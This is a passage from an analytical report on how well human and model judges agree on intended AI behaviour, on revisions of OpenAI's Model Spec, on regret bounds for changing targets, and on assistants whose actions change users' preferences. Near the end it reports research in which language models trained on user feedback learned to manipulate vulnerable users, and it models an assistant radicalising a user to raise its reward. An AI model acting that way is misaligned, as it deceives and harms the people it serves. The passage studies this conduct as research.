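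Spizzirri would add that a rule for resolving conflicts is itself a value, so people can disagree about it too, and the regress ends only with an arbitrary choice. Such a choice can be fine when people care little about the outcome. Countries chose which side of the road to drive on more or less arbitrarily, for example, and each now has a correct side. But the neighbor who wants his address kept private cares a great deal about the outcome, so he needs a reason to accept the process. Gabriel and Keeling's demand for justification is an attempt to provide one.

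The argument from plurality therefore shows that there are many possible targets, and that for some requests there may be none until somebody chooses. A hospital that adopts a standard through an agreed process gives its assistant a target, at least for the requests the standard covers. The mistake bounds then apply to departures from that standard. A patient who rejects the process could accept that the assistant never departs from the standard and still object to its answers.

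## How far human judges and written rules agree on the intended answer

When a hospital adopts a standard for its AI assistant, the assistant has a single target only on requests where the people applying the standard reach the same answer. Researchers have measured how often judges agree, both when they apply a written rule and when they pick the response they prefer.

A disagreement between judges can have at least four causes. One judge may have misread the request or clicked the wrong button, which is noise. The judges may want different things. They may read the same rule differently because it is ambiguous. Or they may have no settled answer. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) counts unclear instructions as noise too, because better instructions would remove the disagreement. But if the instructions are the target, a study has to count their ambiguity separately.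 The causes can also interact. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) points out that people from different groups may read the same ambiguous text in systematically different ways.

### A stress test of OpenAI's Model Spec

A model specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, is a developer's written statement of how its models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for requests that such documents handle badly. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models express in real conversations. For each pair, they had language models write requests on which an assistant can't fully serve both values, then rewrite each request to favor one value or the other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph telling his board that moving to the cloud will definitely save 50% on IT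 costs, with no caveats.

The researchers collected responses from twelve models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and used a language model to score, from 0 to 6, how strongly each response favored each value. At least two models differed significantly in over 220,000 of the more than 300,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged in over 70,000. These differences alone don't show a problem with any rule, since different companies may want different behavior.

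To test a rule, the researchers had three models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) judge whether each response from five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec. One of the judges, o3, was also one of the five models tested. A response failed if a majority of the judges called it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| 1,000 scenarios drawn from | All five models pass | At least one fails | All five fail |
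|---|---|---|---|
| All scenarios | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| Scenarios where the twelve models disagree strongly | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| Scenarios where OpenAI's models disagree strongly | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The last column is the most informative. If five models give very different responses and none complies, the rule may allow no response. Zhang and colleagues found cases like this, in which helping the user broke a safety restriction and refusing broke the instruction to assume good intentions. If the target is a set of acceptable responses, that set is empty in these cases. But five models can also fail a clear rule in different ways, so the 5.1% may include cases with no contradiction.

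Judges can also accept different responses to the same request. When one user asked how to build tools for self-defense, all five models refused to explain how to make a firearm, but only some suggested legal alternatives. The judges passed every response. The researchers conclude that the Model Spec isn't detailed enough to separate good responses from mediocre ones. That may be right, but a developer could also intend to accept both.

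### How much the model judges agreed

The three judges also disagreed with each other. Across 5,000 responses, pairs of judges gave the same verdict 67.5%, 72.4% and 76.8% of the time, or 72.3% on average. The judges flagged about 40% of responses on average, so two judges flagging at random at that rate would agree 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% of the time.

Fleiss' kappa, a statistic for agreement among several judges, subtracts this chance agreement and divides by the most that the judges could have gained over it:

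κ = (0.723 − 0.520) / (1 − 0.520) = 0.42.

A value of 0 means the judges agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. Researchers usually call 0.42 moderate agreement. With three judges and two possible verdicts, a value of 0.42 implies that all three agreed on about 58% of the responses.

Differences in strictness can explain only part of the disagreement between Claude 4 Sonnet and o3. Claude flagged 48.1% of the responses and o3 flagged 35.5%, so if Claude had applied the same reading more strictly, they would have disagreed on 12.6%. They disagreed on 32.5%. o3 alone flagged about 10% of the responses, and Claude alone flagged about 22.5%.

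The judges seem to disagree mainly because the rule is ambiguous. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the assistant wrote one. o3 passed the curriculum because it contained nothing false, while Claude flagged it as inaccurate because it left out well-established theories. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and attributed most of them to different interpretations of the Model Spec rather than to oversights.

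### What the stress test can't settle

The scenarios were built to force a conflict, so even the 1.1% is not an estimate for ordinary use. The judges were models too, and human readers might share an understanding of the Model Spec that the models lack, or might disagree just as much. The results also depend heavily on how the verdicts are combined. In the scenarios where OpenAI's models disagreed most, all five failed 9.7% of the time by majority vote, but 49.4% of the time if one judge's objection was enough.

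The models date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have repeated the test on newer ones. Other audits measure how well models follow the rules. In *SpecEval* (2025), a developer's own model both wrote the responses and judged them against the developer's document. There, claude-3-7-sonnet scored 84% on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's equivalent of the Model Spec, and gpt-4.1 scored 79% on OpenAI's document.

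*How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* tests later models with an automated auditor that tries to provoke violations. The violation rate fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6, and from 11.7% for GPT-4o to 3.6% for GPT-5.2. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) announced OpenAI's own suite for measuring how well models follow the Model Spec.

Newer models break the rules less often under that auditor's tests, but this doesn't show that the rules have become clearer. If a rule supports two readings of a request, a response that fits either may not count as a violation, so the violation rate can fall while the ambiguity remains.

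Some documents deliberately leave conflicts between principles unresolved. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) objected that Anthropic's constitution let the model decide how to balance competing principles, and so didn't specify the intended behavior when they conflicted. Readers can't find the intended answer to such a conflict in the document, however carefully they read it.

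### Asking the public

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) also compared the Model Spec with what people want. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four responses to each of up to 20 prompts, which OpenAI had chosen because the ideal answer might be subjective. A reasoning model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time on average. If this figure counts pairs of responses, random rankings would agree 50% of the time, so the agreement corrected for chance is about (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

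The gaps were largest for political content, sexual or graphic content, and critiques of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. They could have several causes. For example, participants who disagreed with a ranking may have disliked the rule, or the model may have misread it. OpenAI acknowledges that the Model Spec is inherently underspecified and that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably affected how it interpreted the text. That training could have raised the agreement.

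OpenAI separated proposed clarifications, where the Model Spec had left room for interpretation, from changes of principle, where participants wanted something it didn't support. OpenAI adopted some proposals and deferred or rejected others. During the internal review, the researchers could also find out which interpretation the company had intended. Some of the ambiguity is therefore underdetermination, meaning that the text leaves the answer open even though the company knows what it meant. The researchers can't resolve a political disagreement among users by finding out what the company meant.

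The same participants also wrote and rated criteria for good responses. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released these criteria for 986 prompts in *CoVal*. One prompt asks about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. On average, the people who rated each criterion wanted the response to avoid religious commentary unless asked and to include relevant Islamic context, though a response can hardly do both.

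In a follow-up, 982 people judged new responses to 140 of the prompts. Scores based on these criteria correctly predicted a person's preference between two responses a little over 60% of the time, and matched the order in the crowd's combined ranking about 75% of the time. A combined ranking can be steadier than individual choices. If 60% of people prefer one response, a majority of a random group of 17 will prefer it about 80% of the time. A developer who aims at the majority's choice then has a fairly stable target, but 40% of people still want the other response. Hitzig and colleagues accept that when preferences are split, there may be "no single stable target to predict" under the chosen aggregation method.

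This work has a precedent in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), in which researchers collected principles from the public and trained a language model on them.

### Why annotators prefer different responses

The public-input studies used synthetic, deliberately sensitive prompts. The data that developers use to train reward models provides better evidence about ordinary requests, although the main study is older. That study, *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024, led by a different Zhang), examined two datasets whose prompts came mostly from real users. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, each judged by four annotators, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each judged by three to five.

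The researchers called a pair of responses diverging if annotators disagreed about which was better, excluding pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging. Weighted kappa, which treats strong preferences in opposite directions as a worse disagreement than a slight difference, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

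The share of pairs on which annotators disagree is weak evidence of why they disagree, partly because it rises with the number of annotators. Suppose every pair has a better response and each of four annotators independently picks the wrong one 10% of the time. These errors alone would make them disagree on 1 − 0.9⁴ − 0.1⁴ ≈ 34% of pairs.

To find the causes, the researchers read samples of about 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and then checked their categories on 50 more. A pair could have several causes.

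| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Request with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |

Most of these disagreements reflect differences between people. When users ask whether to give a gold or silver necklace, some want a short answer and others want a list of considerations. Both answers may be acceptable, but the annotators had to compare them. In other cases the request was unclear. When a user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one response introduced itself as a server and the other displayed a database prompt. The user hadn't stated a purpose, and asking about it could show which response they wanted.

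Disagreement caused by errors in a response is closer to noise, since annotators may miss the errors, though they may also disagree about how much an error matters. The researchers agreed only moderately on the causes of disagreement (kappa of about 0.6), so the percentages are rough.

Standard reward models don't preserve these distinctions. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the models favored one response about as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed.

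### Asking the same person again

Asking the same person twice, as suggested earlier, can separate firm disagreement from uncertainty. Two studies have done this with real participants.

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Each patient had features such as expected years of life gained and time on the waiting list. In the larger of two experiments, participants answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six cases appeared twice per session, with the order of patients and features shuffled to make the repeats harder to recognize. The analysis covers 52 people.

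Stability here means the share of a person's answers to a repeated case that match their more common answer. If the average stability is s and its standard deviation across people is σ, the average chance that two of one person's answers differ is about 2(s(1 − s) − σ²). If a share p of all answers favors one patient, the chance that two people chosen at random give different answers is about 2p(1 − p). The last two columns of the table use these formulas.

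| Case | Favored the more popular patient | Average stability | Two people differ | One person differs from herself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy 1 | 99.2% | 99.0% | 2% | 2% |
| Easy 2 | 99.7% | 99.6% | 1% | 1% |
| Easy 3 | 99.5% | 99.4% | 1% | 1% |
| Contested 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% | 47% | 20% |
| Contested 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% | 50% | 19% |
| Contested 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% | 40% | 17% |

If people were split into camps with firm views, the last column would be zero for the contested cases. If everyone were equally uncertain, the last two columns would match. The results fall in between, which suggests that people hold different views but that many of those views are not firm.

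Careless mistakes explain little of the instability. They should happen about as often on easy cases as on hard ones, but people changed their answers on easy cases only 1% or 2% of the time. Participants also took longer when they departed from their usual choice, and they changed their answers more often when their other answers implied that they valued the two patients almost equally. The contested cases seem to be close calls on which these people had no settled answer.

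Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each session and compared the models' predictions on all possible pairs of patients. Models from two sessions of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs on average, and models of different people agreed on nearly as many, 73.4%. More than half of the apparent inconsistency within a person could come from fitting a model to only 60 answers, because models fitted to simulated participants who followed one fixed rule agreed on only 88.6% of pairs.

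*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports the larger trial, in which 404 people completed three to five sessions. When a case was repeated, participants departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the case involved more trade-offs. This instability limits how well an AI system can predict a person's answers. Models trained on individual participants' answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one.

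Some participants gradually relied on fewer features. They may have become tired or worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues say that choices alone don't show which explanation is right, although a developer would want to ignore changes caused by tiredness and follow those that reflect what matters to people. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), a qualitative study of the same kind of decision, also questions the assumption that people have stable, well-defined moral preferences.

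The kidney experiments required participants to choose a patient even if they had no preference. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) show in *Mind the Gap* how much this can matter, though for language models instead of people. They asked 24 models to compare abstract values and allowed them to answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". These two options made up between 48% and 100% of the answers, depending on the model, and a forced choice would have recorded all of those answers as definite preferences.

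### How many ordinary requests are contested

People agree almost completely on some cases, such as the easy kidney decisions. Some written rules also leave little to interpret. One is the Model Spec's rule that models should never generate sexual content involving minors, which Chan cites in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*. Chan also cites the statement in Claude's constitution that Claude should avoid drastic, catastrophic or irreversible actions, but judges could easily disagree about what counts as drastic.

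Nobody seems to have measured directly what share of ordinary requests is contested, but the two preference datasets allow a rough estimate. In MultiPref, annotators' preferences diverged on 39% of response pairs. In about 5% of those, one response complied and the other refused, which is about 2% of all pairs. In HelpSteer2, preferences diverged on 24% of pairs, and about 4% of those paired compliance with refusal, or about 1% of all pairs. So people may disagree about whether to answer at all on roughly 1% to 2% of ordinary requests.

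A broader definition gives a higher figure. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one response and others the other. These disagreements include many about length and format in which both responses may be acceptable.

Both estimates are uncertain. The lower one relies on a few hand-coded pairs, and it misses requests on which people would have disagreed if they had seen different responses. The results also depend on the kind of request. Disagreements about how to refuse accounted for 20% of the diverging pairs sampled from MultiPref and none of those from HelpSteer2.

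Even the lower estimate rules out perfect performance. As in the earlier example of two judges, if opinion splits evenly on 1% to 2% of requests and the assistant can't tell whose standard applies, its error rate will be at least 0.5% to 1%. That is 5,000 to 10,000 errors per million requests.

### Agreement on common cases and on rare ones

A high average rate of agreement can hide a complete lack of agreement on rare requests. Suppose judges agree 99.5% of the time on common requests, which make up 99% of the total, and only 50% of the time on the rest. Their overall agreement is

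0.99 × 99.5% + 0.01 × 50% = 99.0%.

If they agreed on 90% of the rare requests instead, overall agreement would be 99.4%. A developer who looks only at that average would barely notice the difference.

A random sample of requests may not include any that divide the judges. If one request in 1,000 divides them, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no such requests. If only one in a million does, even a sample of 10,000 has a 99% chance of containing none.

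A larger problem is that judges can agree on common cases while following different rules. In the first easy kidney case, one patient would gain 20 years of life and had waited five years, while the other would gain five years and had waited three. A judge who cares only about years gained and a judge who cares only about waiting time would both choose the first patient. In the first contested case, one patient would gain 25 years and had waited five, while the other would gain 20 years and had waited seven. The same two judges would disagree here, but we could not have told from their choices in the easy case which rule each was following.

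It also isn't always obvious which cases will divide people. In the smaller of their two experiments, Boerstler and colleagues designed three cases to be controversial, but only one produced less than 75% agreement.

A developer can look for such cases by choosing requests in which two considerations conflict, as the stress test of the Model Spec did. She will find more disagreements this way than by random sampling, but she will still need data from real use to learn how often they arise.

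## Targets that change over time, with or without the system's influence

A study of how much judges agree measures the standard at one time. A year later, the developer may have rewritten the rules, or the judges may have changed their minds. If the intended answer to the same request changes, no fixed function of the request is correct for the whole period, even if there was only one correct answer on any given day.

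### Dated revisions of the Model Spec

OpenAI dates its revisions, so outsiders can trace some of these changes. *Introducing the Model Spec* presented a first draft in May 2024, and *Sharing the latest Model Spec* presented a revision in February 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* lists four more revisions.

| Date | Main changes |
|---|---|
| September 12, 2025 | Principles for agents that act in the world; a new style of refusal called safe completion |
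| October 27, 2025 | Guidance on signs of delusion and mania; a section on users' ties to other people |
| December 18, 2025 | A section for users aged 13 to 17 |
| August 18, 2026 | Clearer principles on how the assistant relates to teenagers; guidance on false premises; removal of guidance for older models |

At least one revision of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) seems to have reversed the intended answer to a request. Suppose a 16-year-old asks an assistant that knows his age to act out a bloody gladiator fight with him. Under the October version, the assistant should comply with requests for roleplay, within safety rules that apply to users of every age. Since December 18, it should refuse violent immersive roleplay with users aged 13 to 17. If the general rules allowed the fight, the correct label changed from "answer" to "decline". Adding the user's age to the input doesn't make the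 target fixed, because his age was the same before and after the revision.

Other revisions extend a partial target without contradicting it. The principles for agents, for example, cover requests that earlier versions had left largely undefined. Some revisions may change only the wording. The first draft included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind", while the October 2025 version calls for evidence-based answers to factual questions such as whether the Earth is flat. An assistant could follow both by stating the evidence without trying to persuade the user.

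A rule can also become unnecessary. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), one section of the Spec advised earlier models to show their work before answering hard calculations, but newer models learn to do this without the advice.

OpenAI's Model Spec and its models don't change at the same time. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe behavior up to three months ahead, and training may lag behind a revision. This complicates comparisons between models. On its own tests, OpenAI found that GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. The company attributes most of the improvement since GPT-4o to better models and a small part to judging older models by newer rules. Some of the answers counted as GPT-4o's failures may therefore have been correct under the rules in force when OpenAI trained it.

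Smaller changes may never appear in the Model Spec. In March 2026, OpenAI updated a model to use fewer phrases like "If you want…". It's unclear whether OpenAI had changed its idea of a good reply or the model had been falling short of the old one.

### Regret against a moving comparator

An assistant can have low static regret while completely ignoring a revision. Suppose a developer replaces one rule with another after 6,000 of 10,000 rounds, the two rules disagree on 20% of requests, and the class contains only these two. Over all the rounds, the old rule makes 800 errors, all after the revision, and the new rule makes 1,200, all before it. The old rule is therefore the best fixed rule in hindsight, and the weighted algorithm follows it to the end because the new rule never makes up for its early errors. The learner's static regret is close to zero, although it gets 20% of requests wrong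 for the last 4,000 rounds.

Dynamic regret compares the learner with a sequence of rules u₁, …, u_T, one for each round:

dynamic regret = Σ ℓₜ(xₜ) − Σ ℓₜ(uₜ),

where xₜ is the learner's choice and ℓₜ the loss in round t. In the foreword to Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2026), Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi describes this freedom to choose a changing comparator as something statistical learning lacks. In the example, the sequence that follows the old rule for 6,000 rounds and the new one afterwards makes no errors, so the learner's dynamic regret is about 800.

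If the comparator may change its rule every round, it can match any record of labels, just as a single rule that uses the round number can. The theory therefore limits how much the comparator may change. A switching comparator uses one rule at a time and changes it at most S times.

The regret bound for switching comparators follows from the bound for a finite class, by treating every allowed sequence as a single rule. With N rules and T rounds, the number of sequences that switch exactly S times is

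M = N · (N − 1)^S · C(T − 1, S),

where C(T − 1, S) counts the ways to choose the rounds at which the switches happen. Putting M in place of N gives an expected regret of at most √(½ · T · ln M). (Counting sequences with fewer switches as well makes no visible difference here.) If the developer announces the date of each switch, the learner doesn't have to consider the other dates, and the factor C(T − 1, S) disappears.

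| Switches in 10,000 rounds, 1,024 rules | Regret bound, dates unknown | Regret bound, dates known |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 186 | 186 |
| 10 | 875 | 617 |
| 100 | 2,507 | 1,871 |
| 1,000 | 7,136 | 5,890 |

A learner that answers or declines by coin flip makes 5,000 errors on average, so its expected regret never exceeds 5,000. The bounds in the last row exceed 5,000, so they guarantee nothing better than coin flipping. When the switch dates are unknown, this happens from about 450 switches, or one every 22 rounds.

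If some allowed sequence is always right, the halving algorithm can also run on sequences. With ten switches at unknown dates, it makes at most log₂ M = 221 mistakes, where M is the number of allowed sequences. If the dates are known, it can start again after each switch and make at most 10 mistakes in each of the 11 periods, or 110 in total. The difference, about half of the larger bound, comes from not knowing when the standard changed.

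By this measure, the published revisions of the Model Spec are a mild change. There have been only a few, their dates are public, and a widely used assistant answers an enormous number of requests between them. Unannounced changes in what users or annotators want are harder to handle because nobody knows how many there are.

No computer could keep a separate weight for each of the M sequences, which number about 10⁶⁶ for ten switches. Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth's *Tracking the Best Expert* (1998) gives an algorithm that needs only one weight per rule. After each round, the algorithm moves a small share of each rule's weight to the others, so even a rule that has been wrong for a long time keeps some weight. If the share equals the expected rate of switching, here 0.1%, the bound for ten switches is about 881 instead of 875.

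### Gradual change and path length

Counting switches treats a slight adjustment like a complete reversal. If rules have numerical settings, a better measure is the path length, the total distance the comparator moves:

P = ‖u₂ − u₁‖ + ‖u₃ − u₂‖ + … + ‖u_T − u_{T−1}‖.

Suppose an assistant declines requests whose risk score is above a cutoff between 0 and 1. After each round it learns the intended cutoff, and its loss is the distance between the intended cutoff and the one it used. If the intended cutoff drifts down from 0.7 to 0.3 over 10,000 rounds, the total distance it moves, P, is 0.4, regardless of the number of steps. If it instead jumps between 0.7 and 0.3 every 100 rounds, it makes 99 jumps of 0.4 each, so P is 39.6.

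A simple learner for this problem moves its cutoff by a fixed step η toward the intended one after each round. Its dynamic regret is at most (1 + 2P)/(2η) + ηT/2, which follows from adding up how much closer each step brings it to the target and subtracting how far the target moves away. The first term is the cost of moving too slowly, and the second is the cost of overreacting. The best step size, η = √((1 + 2P)/T), gives

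dynamic regret ≤ √(T(1 + 2P)).

The bound is about 134 for the slow drift and 896 for the jumps. The average distance from the intended cutoff is therefore at most about 0.013 in the first case and 0.09 in the second.

The best step size depends on P, which the learner doesn't know in advance. In *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments* (2018), Lijun Zhang, Shiyin Lu and Zhi-Hua Zhou handle this without knowing P by running several copies of the learner with different step sizes and giving more weight to those that do well. For convex losses with bounded slopes and a bounded range of settings, their method achieves dynamic regret of order √(T(1 + P)) for every comparator at once, and they prove that no algorithm can improve on this order.

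The coin-flip labels from the lower bound for static regret show why. Divide 10,000 such rounds into 100 blocks of 100. In each block, the better of "always answer" and "always decline" makes about four fewer errors than the expected 50. A comparator that picks the better rule in each block therefore makes about 400 fewer errors than any learner on average, while one that must keep the same rule throughout makes only about 40 fewer.

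High dynamic regret doesn't always mean an assistant missed a change, because a developer who allows the comparator many changes may be asking her assistant to follow noise.

### Recovery after each change

Dynamic regret is a total, so it can be low on average even if the learner recovers very slowly from one revision. Adaptive regret compares the learner with the best fixed rule on every interval of consecutive rounds, including one that starts just after a revision. In *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2015), Amit Daniely, Alon Gonen and Shai Shalev-Shwartz gave an algorithm whose regret on every interval of L rounds is of order √L, up to logarithmic factors. It starts new copies of a basic learner at regular times and favors those that have done well recently. A copy that starts just after a revision learns only from the new labels.

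For 1,024 rules and 10,000 rounds, the bound over L rounds is of the order of √(L · ln(1,024 × 10,000)). Ignoring the constant, this is about 254 for the first 4,000 rounds after a revision, 80 for the first 400, and 16 for the first 16. The bound therefore allows the learner to be wrong in every round immediately after a change, but limits its errors over longer periods.

Herbster and Warmuth's algorithm also recovers quickly. When it is set for ten switches, a newly correct rule has at least about one millionth of the total weight, and it outweighs the old rule after the old rule makes at most 40 errors. If the two rules disagree on 20% of requests, 40 errors take about 200 rounds. The static algorithm in the earlier example hadn't recovered after 4,000 rounds.

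These times are counted in errors, so recovery is slow for rare requests. If only one request in 100,000 is a teenager's request for violent roleplay, the system will need about four million requests to make 40 errors, and somebody has to label each error by the new standard. A developer who wrote the revision can speed this up by generating examples of the affected requests and training on those.

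### When the assistant changes the person

In all of these results, we can treat the standard as changing independently of what the assistant does. But people who use an assistant every day may also change because of it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that and order fast food. It is unclear which request should count, and even more so if the assistant, trained to maximize her satisfaction, has been soothing her worries about her health in the meantime.

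Carroll and colleagues model such cases as a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has situations s, actions a, probabilities of what happens next and a reward function that scores each step. The dynamic version adds the person's cognitive state θ, which covers anything that affects her judgments, such as her preferences, beliefs and mood. Each cognitive state has its own reward function R_θ, and the assistant's actions can move her from one state to another.

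A policy π, which tells the assistant what to do in each situation, is optimal with respect to θ if it maximizes the expected total of R_θ over the whole run. The problem is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every θ that the person could reach, even though each θ has an optimal policy.

In one paper's main example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which lets him return to his natural state.

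| Reward per step | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | +100 |

Each version of Bob also judges what the assistant does to the other version. Natural Bob wouldn't want to see conspiracy theories even if he came to believe them, and influenced Bob would want to see them even if he stopped believing them.

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and the assistant acts ten times. The totals then depend on which Bob does the judging.

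| Policy | Natural Bob judges every step | Influenced Bob judges every step | Bob judges each step as he is at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never show them | +100 | −1,000 | +100 |
| Always show them | −1,000 | +1,000 | +800 |

The last column is the real-time objective. The first step gives a reward of -100 and each of the other nine gives 100, so turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist is the better policy. It already scores higher with three steps, 100 to 30. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximize clicks over time have a similar objective, because each click reflects the user's state at that moment.

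The initial-reward objective uses only Bob's judgment at the start, as when a developer fits a reward model once and then trains against it. The assistant leaves Bob alone if he starts out natural. If he starts out influenced, it keeps him that way, influencing him again if he recovers by chance. Fitting a new reward model later may not help, because influenced Bob will ask for more influence.

Relying on a person's initial judgment doesn't even prevent the assistant from changing them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek most wants to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. By his original standard, the assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he is unhappy at every step.

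### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ in whose judgment counts.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Changing her can pay |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Changing her can pay even with a single step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Locks in her first views and can still change her |
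| Natural shifts reward | The person's as she would have developed without the assistant | Can still change her and gives up on improving her views |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, provided the assistant doesn't alter how she develops | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's at the current step, ignoring the future | Clickbait still pays, and the assistant can't plan |
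| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen in advance | Somebody has to choose, and it can still change her |
| ParetoUD | Every version, none of which may prefer inaction | Often allows only inaction |

The UD in ParetoUD stands for unambiguous desirability. Natural Bob gives inaction the highest possible total, and every step that shows him conspiracy theories lowers the total by 110, so he vetoes everything except inaction.

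All eight objectives either permit influence that seems undesirable or are too cautious to be useful. The evidence is a set of small invented examples, which prove that each objective fails somewhere but don't show how often it would fail in practice. Carroll and colleagues accept that a privileged reward works well if the developer picks a version of the person that leads to good behavior, but they see no general method for picking one.

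Another problem with the real-time objective is that it adds up rewards from versions of Bob who may not share a scale. If we divided influenced Bob's rewards by 20, he would score the two actions −5 and +5 but still want the same things. Showing him conspiracy theories would then earn at most 5 per step, while doing nothing would earn 10, so the assistant would leave him alone. The ambiguity doesn't depend on the scale, because each version's best policy stays the same.

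Planning less far ahead doesn't reliably help either. A system that optimizes the real-time objective doesn't influence Bob if it plans only one or two steps ahead. But clickbait earns reward immediately and reduces the user's trust only later, so a system that plans one step ahead will choose it, even though one that plans further ahead may not.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues looked for such influence in language models that they trained with reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with the others. The experiment shows what this kind of training can reward, but real people may be harder or easier to influence than simulated ones.

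### Why adding the person's state doesn't settle whose standard counts

Making Bob's cognitive state part of the input seems to be an easy way to remove the contradiction between natural and influenced Bob. The correct action is then "do nothing" if he is natural and "show" if he is influenced, which is a valid target function. With two states and two actions, there are only four possible rules, so the halving algorithm makes at most two mistakes.

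But the assistant now partly controls which inputs it gets. It can leave Bob alone for 10,000 rounds and make no mistakes, or it can turn him into a conspiracy theorist in the first round, which counts as one mistake, and give him what he wants for the other 9,999. An assistant that deliberately chooses the second option stays within the mistake bound.

Carroll and colleagues consider the same proposal. If the reward for a step depends on Bob's state, the developer must still specify how. The obvious choice, using Bob's judgment at that step, is the real-time objective again, which rewards the assistant for changing him. If the developer doesn't specify how, the correct behavior remains undefined.

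They also proved that once she has chosen how to score whole histories of situations, actions and cognitive states, an ordinary decision process with a single reward function can represent her choice if its states include the history. A fixed target therefore exists as soon as somebody decides whose judgment counts, but the proof doesn't determine whose judgment that should be.

A second example shows this with the same rewards and transitions as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. When she is tired, she doesn't want nudges. Once she has exercised and feels energized, she is glad of them and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Many people would side with energized Diana but with natural Bob, although no rule based only on rewards and transitions can do both.

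The developer could add the kind of influence to the input, to distinguish a trainer that gives Diana honest encouragement from one that lies to her. That would separate many cases, but the developer would still have to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable. She couldn't learn this from Bob's judgments, because the two versions of him disagree.

In practice, developers do decide whether a user's earlier or later preferences count for more. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the assistant may not form a relationship that undermines a user's "capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions". A user who had lost interest in his friends after months of talking to an assistant might be content, but because the rule covers desire, his contentment wouldn't make the assistant's behavior acceptable. OpenAI has in effect given more weight to his earlier preferences.

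### Retraining on judgments that the system has shaped

Developers often respond to change by collecting new labels and retraining. If the deployed model affects the labels, each retraining changes the problem for the next one. Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt studied this in *Performative Prediction* (2020). In their model, deploying a rule with settings θ produces data from a distribution D(θ).

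A rule is performatively stable if it has the lowest expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining on those data leaves it unchanged. A rule is performatively optimal if no other rule would have a lower loss after its own deployment. In symbols, with ℓ(z; θ) for the loss of θ on a data point z,

stable: θ_S minimizes E[ℓ(z; θ)] over θ, with z drawn from D(θ_S);

optimal: θ_O minimizes E[ℓ(z; θ)] over θ, with z drawn from D(θ).

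Suppose an assistant tells users what share of people prefer frank feedback, and some users then adopt the majority's view. If the assistant announces a share f, the true share becomes 0.35 + 0.4f, so announcing 50% makes the true share 55%. After retraining on that result, the assistant announces 55%, and the true share becomes 57%. With repeated retraining, both shares converge to 58.3%, the stable point at which the announcement is accurate.

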